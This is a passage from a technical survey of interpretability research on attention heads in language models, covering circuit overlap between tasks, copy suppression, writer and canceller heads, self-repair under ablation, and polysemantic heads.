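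Merullo and colleagues suspect that the content gatherers may identify the object being asked about too late for the inhibition heads to use that information. The content gatherers do this in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

### What an overlap of 78% counts

Merullo and colleagues report that the circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. The 32 are all the heads that belong to either circuit: 25 in both, four only in IOI (the three inhibition heads and the negative mover) and three only in Colored Objects (the content gatherers). This way of measuring overlap is called the Jaccard index:

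$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{25}{25+4+3} \approx 0.78$$

The same 25 heads make up 86% of the IOI circuit and 89% of the Colored Objects circuit, so the percentage of overlap depends on which circuit is the denominator. It also depends on the threshold for counting a head. Merullo and colleagues counted the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching because this was the smallest cut-off that included the heads they had assigned to both circuits. They say they have no exact solution for measuring overlap.

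Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two heads. That is a weak baseline, because some heads may matter for almost any prompt with repeated words. A better comparison is with other tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and must choose a number above 32. In the world capitals task, it completes "The capital of France is".

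| Circuit | Compared with | Shared, of all its components | Shared, of its heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | IOI | 3 of 18 | 3 of 9 |
| Greater-than | Colored Objects | 4 of 18 | 4 of 9 |
| World capitals | Both | 4 of 16 | 4 of 7 |

Merullo and colleagues give the lower fractions, between 17% and 25%. These understate how similar the circuits are, because at least half of each new circuit consists of feed-forward layers, which could not count as shared. The experimenters patched only heads when they traced the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, so those circuits contain only heads. The figures in the last column are fairer, and they are well above chance but still far below 86%.

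The heads that the greater-than circuit shares with IOI are all induction heads. Merullo and colleagues had predicted that the capitals task would reuse mover heads, and it did. But a head that attends to "France" and raises the logit of "Paris" is passing on information that earlier feed-forward layers placed at that position, rather than copying the word it attends to. "Copies the attended name" therefore describes such a head too narrowly, even though it is accurate on IOI.

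Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need the same strategy as IOI, selecting one item from a list in the text, so the high overlap between the two tasks is not an estimate for tasks in general. The overlap also shrank in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL behaved the same way on Colored Objects, four as movers and one as a negative mover, even though none of them was in the top ten for that task.

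### Changing the prompts within one task

If two tasks can share most of a circuit, we might expect two versions of one task to share all of it. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani et al., 2024) tested the original IOI circuit in GPT-2 small on prompts that should defeat the procedure attributed to it. For example, if both names occur twice, dropping the repeated name doesn't leave a single answer. The circuit still worked on these prompts and reused all of its components, with some additional input connections. This supports the idea that the heads are useful beyond the original templates. It also counts against the proposed procedure, which should fail on these prompts and so can't fully explain how the circuit succeeds.

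Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found much less carry-over. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity (such as three people instead of two) or the subject matter. For each variant they searched for a new circuit in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B. Their circuits consist of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. They scored every edge with a fast approximation to patching and kept the top 5%.

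They measured how well a circuit $C$ reproduces the full model $G$ by its faithfulness,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component's activation taken from a contrasting prompt. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit. Rai and colleagues then tested each variant's circuit on another variant's prompts. They counted a failure if it did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise.

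| Task | Carries over both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits carried over fully in 32% of the pairs. Of the 136 pairs, 101 come from entity binding, so that percentage mostly reflects that task. Each entity binding prompt contains a list of which object is in which box, followed by a question about one box. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

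The GPT-2 small result is the most relevant to the named heads of the IOI circuit. Of its seven pairs of IOI variants, six carried over in only one direction and one in neither. Nainani and colleagues measured something different, so their findings may be compatible with this result even though the two seem to conflict. The circuits for two variants can share heads but differ in which connections matter. The list of heads then looks stable, although neither set of connections can replace the other.

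Rai and colleagues also showed that a single circuit can hide such differences. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and a circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. About 28% of its edges were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity binding circuit. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its high scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. Prompts that people regard as a single task could also involve more than one mechanism, and a head named for its average behavior across them might do its named job on only some of them.

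### Different circuits that do the same thing

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their main task, copying, the model sees five random words followed by a target word and ten distractors, then the same five words again, and has to produce the target. They kept this rule fixed but drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, and added a control condition with words from all four. They searched for circuits three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

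Circuits from different bands overlapped little, with an average Jaccard index of 0.37 in the largest model, Pythia 1.4B. But two circuits from the same band had an index of only 0.39, so nearly all of the difference came from repeating the search. Although circuits from the same band shared few edges, they performed almost equally well on each other's test prompts.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges found for only one band helped that band more than the others. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added one band's own edges. In Pythia 1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band. When they swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands, the output followed the swapped-in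 state at least 94% of the time in every model but the smallest.

This pattern is called "phantom specialization". A model often has several routes that can do the same job, and the search algorithm removes edges one at a time, so a small difference in the prompts can decide which route remains. The heads with familiar names were stable across conditions. In Pythia 1.4B, all 25 heads with the attention pattern expected of induction heads were in the core shared by every condition. The label "induction head" therefore fits these heads well for both common and rare words, at least on this copying task.

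To check that their method could detect different mechanisms, Makou and colleagues also trained small models on a task with two known routes. A cue determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the routes used different components. Circuits for the two routes had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one route, and the edges specific to one route did not help on the other. The method can therefore detect a real difference, although these purpose-built models are an easier case than a pretrained one.

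Makou and colleagues also warn about how researchers test circuits. If a circuit includes an edge from head A to head B, a strict test keeps only that edge, while a looser test keeps everything A sends to any component. In Pythia 1.4B, the core shared by all conditions had an accuracy of about 12% in the strict test and 85 percentage points more in the looser one. Makou and colleagues point out that the comparison of IOI with Colored Objects used the looser level, with heads as the units and one search per task. A shared head may therefore send its output to different places in the two tasks.

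### Why the two conclusions differ

The studies disagree mainly because they changed different things. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the copying rule unchanged, but adding a third person to an IOI prompt, or asking about the eighth box instead of the first, may require different steps. The strictness of the test doesn't explain the disagreement, because Rai and colleagues also kept only the selected edges. The two studies agree where their tasks are most alike, since all nine pairs of sequence completion variants carried over in both directions.

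They also count success differently. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits found on rarer words had an accuracy of 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found on more common words had only 71.7% on rarer ones. Rai and colleagues would probably have recorded this as transfer in only one direction, which they interpret as a sign that one mechanism contains the other or partly overlaps with it. Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for more common words. In a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

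This leaves the 86 one-way pairs open to more than one reading. Rai and colleagues allowed for noise from the choice of test prompts, but not for variation between repeated searches. Structure alone reveals little, since the median edge overlap was 0.55 for pairs that carried over one way and 0.54 for pairs that carried over both ways. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are much better evidence of different mechanisms, because neither circuit could replace the other. Four of the seven are IOI pairs. A researcher who wants to use the IOI names on other prompts should therefore worry more about a change in sentence structure than about a change from common names to rare ones.

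### Circuits for living and non-living nouns

In a semantic task, the effects of two seemingly harmless changes to the test inputs can add up. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for an animate noun such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for an inanimate one such as "storm". They found a circuit in each of four models and then tested it on new sentences, on named entities instead of common nouns, and on both changes together.

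| Model | New sentences | Named entities | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

The table gives each circuit's accuracy, with the full model's accuracy in brackets. With one exception, the circuits performed fairly well under either change alone. With both changes, all four were far less accurate than the full models, which could still do the task. A label could hold for each variation tested separately but fail on a prompt that combines them.

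When Punzo and colleagues repeated the search on new samples, the circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.8 to 1.0. The circuits they found on the named-entity version had an index of only about 0.4 to 0.7 with the original circuits, so variation between searches doesn't explain the lower overlap.

Heads played a fairly small part in these circuits, and the largest contributions came from feed-forward layers. The important heads attended to nearly the same places whether the sentence called for an animate or an inanimate noun, but the information they carried from there changed. Their attention patterns would therefore be a poor basis for calling any of them an "animacy head".

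### Recognising the options and choosing between them

Heads that do a job common to many tasks should recur more often. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) studied prompts with several solved examples, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new case. To answer, the model has to recognise which labels are possible (task recognition) and work out which one fits the new case (task learning).

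Every head received a recognition score and a learning score. Let $a$ be the head's output at the final position, and let $P$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the output vectors of the possible labels. The recognition score is $\lVert Pa \rVert$, the size of the part of $a$ that lies in this space. The learning score is the average gap that the head creates between the correct label's logit and each wrong label's logit, divided by $\lVert Pa \rVert$. A head that raises the logits of "positive" and "negative" equally can score high on recognition, but it scores zero on learning.

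In Llama 3 8B, Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of heads by each score. Removing the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were among the possible labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads reduced this share by only about 10%, but reduced accuracy by about 30%.

Across seven classification datasets (21 pairs), the top recognition heads overlapped more between datasets than the top learning heads did. Induction heads also recurred, and many of them were recognition heads. The greater overlap among recognition heads makes sense, because raising the logits of the labels seen in the examples is useful in any such task, while matching a text to its label requires different knowledge for reviews and for questions. The seven datasets aren't very diverse, though. Two contain film reviews sorted by sentiment, and three involve judging whether one statement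 follows from another.

In one test, Yang and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" in the examples with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1". Removing the recognition heads they had already identified then did much less damage. They take this as evidence that recognition and learning are independent. It also suggests that these heads don't recognise every set of labels, because heads that did should have been just as necessary with the new tokens. "Recognises the possible labels" may be too broad a name for heads that handle some kinds of label word better than others.

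### Shared heads and shared work

Even when two tasks depend on the same heads, it can be hard to tell which part of the work they share. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) chose heads using prompts with 200 copies of "B" and "C" in varying proportions, measuring how the proportions shifted the model's preference between "yes" and "no". Without choosing new heads, they then gave the model a task in ordinary English. The model was given 16 reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and had to answer whether more of them supported one state than the other.

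Removing eight heads chosen using the symbol task lowered Pythia 410M's accuracy on the English reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 points for heads chosen using the reports themselves. So the heads chosen using the symbol task matter for the English task too. But both tasks end in "yes" or "no", and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the heads help weigh the evidence or only help write the answer.

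Another of their tests suggests that the answer words matter. They chose heads using symbol prompts whose answers were "various" and "successful", then changed the answers. Removing these heads reduced the symbols' effect by 77% when the answers were "yes" and "no", but by only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog".

A head can also keep its role while the information it handles changes. Makou and colleagues describe work by Gabriel Franco and others (2026), which found that circuits for single IOI prompts fall into families according to the prompt's template. The same name mover head could keep its high-level role across families while carrying quite different internal signals. The label "name mover" would correctly describe the outcome in every family, but not how the head comes to attend to the right name.

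Shared membership is therefore good evidence that a head's usefulness isn't specific to one set of templates. It doesn't show that the head does the same thing in both tasks, because researchers usually decide membership by the size of a head's effect, and a head can have a large effect on two tasks while helping with one and hurting the other. A head can also do the same thing in both tasks without being counted as shared, as with the heads in GPT-2 XL that moved colours but didn't rank among the ten most important for that task. The case for the mover heads in GPT-2 Medium is stronger because Merullo and colleagues checked what the heads attended to and what they wrote on both tasks, instead of relying on the 78% overlap. But both tasks require the model to copy one item from a short list, so this evidence doesn't show what the heads do in text that offers no such choice.

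## Heads that help on one task and hurt on another

The negative name movers in the IOI circuit, heads 10.7 and 11.10, make GPT-2 small worse at the task by lowering the logit of the right answer, "Mary". They are named only for this effect on IOI. A head that mostly lowered right answers would increase the model's prediction error, so training seems unlikely to produce one.

### Copy suppression

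McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, followed head 10.7 into OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They found that on average the head reduces the model's prediction error, and that its main job is an operation with three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that has already occurred in the text.
2. The head attends back to the earlier occurrence of that token.
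3. The head lowers the token's logit.

The main example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". The earlier layers tend to repeat words from the text, so they predict "love". Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, so the model predicts "war" instead. Without the head, the model predicts a second "love".

The same steps explain why head 10.7 hurts performance on IOI. The name movers in layer 9 predict "Mary", which has already occurred, so head 10.7 attends to it and lowers its logit. This time the repeated word is the right answer, so lowering its logit makes the prediction worse, though not by enough to change the model's top prediction.

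Copy suppression also accounts for behaviour on a different task. Earlier researchers had found heads that do the opposite of induction heads by lowering the logit of the token that came next the first time a sequence appeared. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads and suspected that they suppress the induction heads' prediction. The researchers scored heads from several model families on IOI and on repeated random tokens. Among heads that lowered the right answer's logit on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 had the highest score on each. Random tokens contain no names or grammar, so the head can't be relying on the details of IOI sentences.

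As a first check on ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of tokens where the head most reduced the loss (the model's prediction error), which account for half of the head's benefit. In 80% of the sample, the head attended to an earlier token that the model was already predicting and lowered that token's logit. The sample includes only tokens where the head helped most, so it can't show what the head does the rest of the time.

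### Evidence from the weights

The weights give evidence that doesn't depend on a choice of prompts. Let $E$ be a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, holding the vector that the first feed-forward layer produces from that token alone. Let $W_U$ be the output matrix. Then

$$E\,W_{OV}\,W_U$$

has an entry for every pair of tokens. The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ is the change in the logit of $t$ when the head attends only to $s$, ignoring the final normalisation. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entries (where $s = t$) should be strongly negative. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its row. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

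This also held fairly well on real text. In 78.24% of the cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

For the QK half, the corresponding matrix is

$$W_U^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,E^{\top}$$

where each row stands for a token that the model is predicting and each column for a token in the text. The diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72% of the vocabulary, so a prediction of "love" matches an earlier "love" better than it matches any other token.

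GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to score them, so this result could also arise if the head attends to earlier copies of the current token. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the predicted token's vector with the current token's vector. The match became much weaker, which suggests that the head responds to the prediction.

### What the 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. The head normally adds up vectors from the positions it attends to. They kept the vectors from only the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the others with averages. From each vector they kept, they retained only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. In the example, the head could still lower the logit of "love" but could do little else.

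To compare the resulting predictions with the original ones, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when the two are identical. They defined the share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains as

$$1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{CS}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{MA}}} = 76.9\%$$

where $\bar{D}_{\text{CS}}$ is the average divergence on OpenWebText when the head does only copy suppression, and $\bar{D}_{\text{MA}}$ is the average divergence when mean ablation removes its whole direct effect on the logits. So the cut-down head leaves the predictions 23.1% as far from the original as they would be without the head's direct effect. The figure is not the percentage of tokens on which the head suppresses copying. It also leaves out what the head does through later components, although most of its effect on the loss is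 direct.

The share varies a lot with the restriction and the measure:

| What the head keeps | Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression only | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| All its attention, but only the lowering of the attended token | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Its full output, but only from strongly predicted tokens | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Copy suppression only | Average change in loss | 82% |
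| Copy suppression only | Average size of the change in loss, up or down | 45% |

Restricting the head's output removes more of its effect than restricting its attention, and one likely reason is that the head also suppresses variants of the word it attends to. In 42% of the cases McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The ablation discards this suppression of variants because it keeps only the head's effect on the exact token.

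The larger gap is in explaining when the head acts. For the tokens it keeps, the ablation also keeps the head's real attention weights, so the 76.9% can be reached without explaining why the head attends strongly in one case and weakly in another. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the part of the residual stream that points towards each token's logit, they recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after adjustments that included allowing for related word forms. Some other signal, which they couldn't identify, also affects the head's attention.

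The measure isn't very selective, which is another reason for caution. Head 10.7 scored highest, but the same restrictions preserved more than half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers.

The 45% figure is low partly because the head often changes the loss in ways that copy suppression doesn't explain. Even in ordinary text, it raises the loss almost as often as it lowers it. This isn't unique to negative heads, since most heads in layers 9 to 11 have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. Head 8.10, one of the inhibition heads in IOI, is harmful on most tokens but helpful on average.

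Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help the model hedge. They were at least partly right, because removing head 10.7's direct effect turns the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. But McDougall and colleagues point out that the hedging could be a by-product of suppressing naive copying, and they don't know why training produces such heads.

Even with these gaps, "copy suppression" is a much better name than "negative name mover". It lets readers predict which token the head will make less likely in text that contains no names, and that this will help when the repeated token is wrong. It describes most of what the head does, although the evidence comes from text like GPT-2's training data.

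The name doesn't automatically apply to heads in other models. In GPT-2 Medium, where Merullo and colleagues forced a negative head to attend to wrong colours, the QK test identified two of the three most negative heads on IOI. In a later version of the paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) also studied Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They found copy suppression heads with weaker effects, and some heads did either copy suppression or anti-induction but not both. The heads in these models did not divide clearly into positive and negative on IOI.

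### Writers and cancellers

Researchers who find that a head helps on one task and hurts on another usually don't have a rule like copy suppression to explain it. A recent example comes from work on function vectors, which are activations, assembled from the outputs of certain heads, that can make a model perform a task. For instance, inserting a function vector for antonyms can make the model produce antonyms without any examples. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that candidate heads for such vectors include some that work against the right answer. (This is Han-yu Wang, not the Kevin Wang whose team found the IOI circuit.)

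The models were Pythia 410M, 1B and 1.4B. Each prompt contains four examples of a hidden rule and then a new case. For example, the correct answer to "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3," is "A", because pairs with a sum above 7 get "A". One family of rules mostly compares numbers with a threshold, and the other tests whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Pairing each of the three models with each family gives six settings.

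Wang first picked out 20 to 30 heads per setting, using direct logit attribution and checking how much each head's contribution depended on the labels in the examples. The next step used pairs of prompts with the same final question but different rules. Let $R$ be the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A head's score is the average of

$$\frac{R_{\text{head}} - R_{\text{changed}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{changed}}}$$

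where "original" and "changed" refer to the two rules, and $R_{\text{head}}$ is the result when only this head's direct contribution comes from the original prompt. A score of 0.2 means that the head alone moves the model a fifth of the way back to its original answer. A negative score means that it moves the model further away. Statistically significant heads that scored at least 0.05 are "writers", and those at −0.05 or below are "cancellers".

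This gave 54 writer and 27 canceller assignments, each pairing a head with a task. The 27 canceller assignments involve only 18 different heads, because nine heads are cancellers on both tasks in their model.

The heads kept the same roles on 500 new prompts per setting. Zeroing the cancellers' outputs raised $R$ by 0.13 to 0.29 nats (units of natural logarithm), while zeroing the writers' outputs lowered it by 0.25 to 0.99 nats. Removing the cancellers also raised accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

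The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret than the changes in $R$. The models could barely do the tasks to begin with, scoring only 54.6–60.8% with two possible answers. The gains also depend on the type of ablation. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with averages instead of zeros, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points. Replacing the writers' outputs with averages raised accuracy on the divisibility task by 4.0 to 8.8 points, even though it lowered $R$. The labels "writer" and "canceller" therefore describe effects on the average of $R$, not on accuracy.

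### When cancellers support the answer

The cancellers kept their role when the rule family changed but the format stayed the same. Wang then tested the Pythia 410M groups on two vocabulary tasks. The cancellers still lowered the right answer's logit on country–capital prompts, but removing the cancellers found with the threshold rules lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56 nats on antonyms, so the group strongly supported the answer there. Head 11.4, one of this group, had the most negative average contribution of any canceller on both rule tasks in this model. Removing it alone lowered the right antonym's logit by 0.069 nats and had almost no effect on capitals.

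Head 11.4 does change roles, but only slightly, and it contributes little to the group's reversal. The six heads in the group are 10.8, 11.4, 12.0, 13.1, 14.3 and 19.15. Three of them, 11.4, 12.0 and 14.3, are the cancellers found with the divisibility rules. Removing only these three changed the right antonym's logit by 0.03 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 1.56 nats must therefore depend mainly on the other three heads, alone or in combination with the cancellers. Ablating the six heads one at a time on antonyms would show which ones reverse.

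The measure changed along with the task. On the rule tasks, $R$ compares the right label with the wrong one. On the vocabulary tasks, the score is the right answer's logit alone. If a group of heads raised the logits of all common words equally, removing it would lower this score without making the right answer less likely relative to the alternatives. Wang acknowledges that both changed and suggests varying them separately.

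In one sense a fixed operation must produce the reversal, because the weights don't change between prompts. It is less clear whether a short rule describes the head on both tasks, as copy suppression does for head 10.7. The best evidence that such a rule might exist is that head 11.4's effect depends on what it reads. Nearly all of its negative contribution on the rule tasks comes from the positions of the example labels. When Wang kept the head's attention weights fixed but shuffled which position supplied which value vector, the negative contribution fell by 82% on one task and 52% on the other. The head therefore isn't just adding a constant push against the right label, and different content could make it push toward that label.

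Copy suppression, an obvious candidate explanation, doesn't fit very well. An antonym prompt usually doesn't contain the right answer, so a head that lowers the logits of repeated words wouldn't lower the answer's logit. That would explain why the head stops hurting performance, but not why it raises the right answer's logit.

In every setting, the effect of removing both groups was within 0.09 nats of the sum of their separate effects. This also counts against the idea that the cancellers only suppress what the writers predict. If they did, removing the writers would leave them with nothing to suppress, so removing both groups would have about the same effect as removing the writers alone. The cancellers could still be suppressing predictions from other components. Wang didn't analyse the heads' weights as McDougall and colleagues did for head 10.7, so the study shows that the heads change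 roles but doesn't identify the operation behind the change.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Copy suppression affects the results of ablation experiments. If a researcher removes the heads that predict "Mary", head 10.7 has less to suppress, so it lowers "Mary" by less and the damage looks smaller than it should. This is an example of self-repair, in which later components change in ways that compensate for an ablation.

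Self-repair is why knocking out all three name movers cost only 5% of the logit difference on IOI. McDougall and colleagues measured how much of it came from each later component. If a component contributes $x_c$ to the logit difference before the knockout and $y_c$ after it, its share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all the components after the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39%. Wang and colleagues had even found that head 10.7 made a positive contribution after the knockout.

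When the name movers copy a name, backup name movers attend to it less and negative heads attend to it more. Knocking out the name movers makes the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it, and makes the negative heads attend to it less. Both changes raise the logit difference, but only the negative heads have a large effect on it in normal runs.

The label "backup name mover" therefore describes how a head behaves under an intervention that never occurs in normal use. It doesn't imply that the head's purpose is to stand by in case of failure. Wang and colleagues suggested that such heads exist because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The evidence for this is mixed, because McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, which also produces self-repair, in Pythia models trained without dropout.

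Self-repair isn't limited to IOI. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another increased its effect. They found this surprising, since protection against an ablation that never happens looks like a waste of parameters. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then looked for it in ordinary text, ablating single heads in several models. They defined it as

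$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the right logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is 0.3.

Self-repair occurred in many later heads, but it was incomplete and very uneven. It varied between tokens even for a single head, and it sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so that removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

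Some of this repair comes from no head or neuron at all. Before the model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so LayerNorm scales up everything that remains. If $S'$ is the number after the ablation, and no later component responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

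Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30% of self-repair. They attribute another part to small sets of neurons, which differ between prompts and normally erase some of what earlier components wrote.

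### Do backup heads switch on?

The word "backup" suggests a component that is off until something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the response is there all along, and that ablation only makes it visible. In the IOI part of their study, they varied the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 gradually instead of deleting it. They set $\lambda = 1$ for the heads' normal activation, $\lambda = -1$ for their activation when the two names trade places, and $\lambda = 0$ for the midpoint, where the heads favour neither name. They then measured each later head's contribution $E$ to the logit difference and fitted a straight line:

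$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A head with a negative $\gamma$ contributes more as the name movers' signal gets weaker. The contribution of a true emergency backup would stay flat at first, then rise once the signal was weak enough.

Seven of the ten later heads tested followed a line, all with negative $\gamma$. Head 10.7 had by far the strongest response, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. The seven also included 10.0, one of the three name movers, so a head in the "main" group can also partly compensate for the others.

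Two of the original eight backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response. All ten heads responded when the reference values were computed differently, so the status of those two is unclear. The third exception was head 11.10, whose response was curved until Ahmad and colleagues also controlled the other negative head, 10.7. The response then became linear, with a slope nearly four times as large, because head 10.7 had been masking most of it.

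The weights provide some support for this account. Later heads whose query weights better matched the name movers' output tended to have a $\gamma$ with a larger absolute value (a rank correlation of 0.82), while key and value weights showed no such relation. This fits the earlier finding that name movers change where backup heads attend. But the evidence covers only ten heads on one task, and Ahmad and colleagues note that their extra test points lay between the fitted points, so a different smooth curve might fit as well as a line.

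If they are right, "backup name mover" describes one end of a continuous response. The heads would perform the same operation before and after the knockout, with only their input changed. The name movers' signal presumably also varies between ordinary prompts, and these heads would contribute more whenever it is weak.

Compensation can also occur without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, and changing the previous layer's contribution made the reversal grow or shrink. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain self-repair on IOI, but it makes it less surprising that later components depend on earlier ones in this way.

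### Reading a role from an ablation

Because of self-repair, ablating a component can change the output much less than the component normally contributes to it. The name movers are the clearest case, since they write most of the answer on IOI, yet removing them hardly hurts the model's performance. Rushing and Nanda found the same thing in ordinary text. Head 14 of layer 20 in Pythia 410M has a substantial direct effect on many tokens, but the size of that effect barely predicts how the logit changes when they remove the head.

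Ablation can even make a helpful head look like a negative one. In one of Rushing and Nanda's examples, zero-ablating a last-layer head raised the correct token's logit on tokens where the head had been helping. Only LayerNorm could have caused this, because nothing else came after the head.

A null result from ablating several components together is also weak evidence that they are idle, because their effects can cancel. In Pythia 410M on the threshold rules, removing the writers lowered $R$ by 0.25 nats and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, but removing both groups, 14 heads in total, changed it by 0.00.

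Measuring the component's direct effect as well as ablating it catches many of these cases, but not all. A head that acts through later heads can have a direct effect near zero, and if those later heads compensate for its removal, the ablation effect will be small too.

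## Heads that do several unrelated things in ordinary text

A single operation, copy suppression, explains most of what head 10.7 in GPT-2 small does, both in ordinary text and in the IOI task, where it got its misleading name. Many other heads do apparently unrelated things in different kinds of text, and nobody has found a single operation that explains them. Researchers call these heads polysemantic, and call a head with only one job monosemantic. A name that comes from one task can be accurate for a polysemantic head and still leave out most of what the head does.

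### How researchers survey a head

To survey what a head does, a researcher runs the model on a sample of ordinary text, ideally from its training data, and records where the head is active. "Active" can mean that the head attends strongly to some token, that it writes a large vector, or that removing it raises the model's loss. The choice of definition affects which cases are recorded, because a head can attend strongly to a token and write almost nothing. The researcher then sorts the cases into groups, looks for a rule that describes each group, and checks by ablation whether the model depends on the head in each one.

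High attention alone is a poor guide to a head's importance. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied how language models translate words that depend on context, such as pronouns. One head in the model EuroLLM 1.7B attended strongly from such a word in the translation to its counterpart in the source sentence. Setting this attention to values between 1% and 99% never changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Maka and colleagues suspect that other heads do the same job, so this head may still contribute.

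Kadem and Zheng point out that ablating a polysemantic head disrupts all of its functions at once, so the damage can't be traced to one of them. Researchers can get around this by ablating the head on prompts that call for only one behaviour, or at only one position in the text.

### One head in a four-layer model

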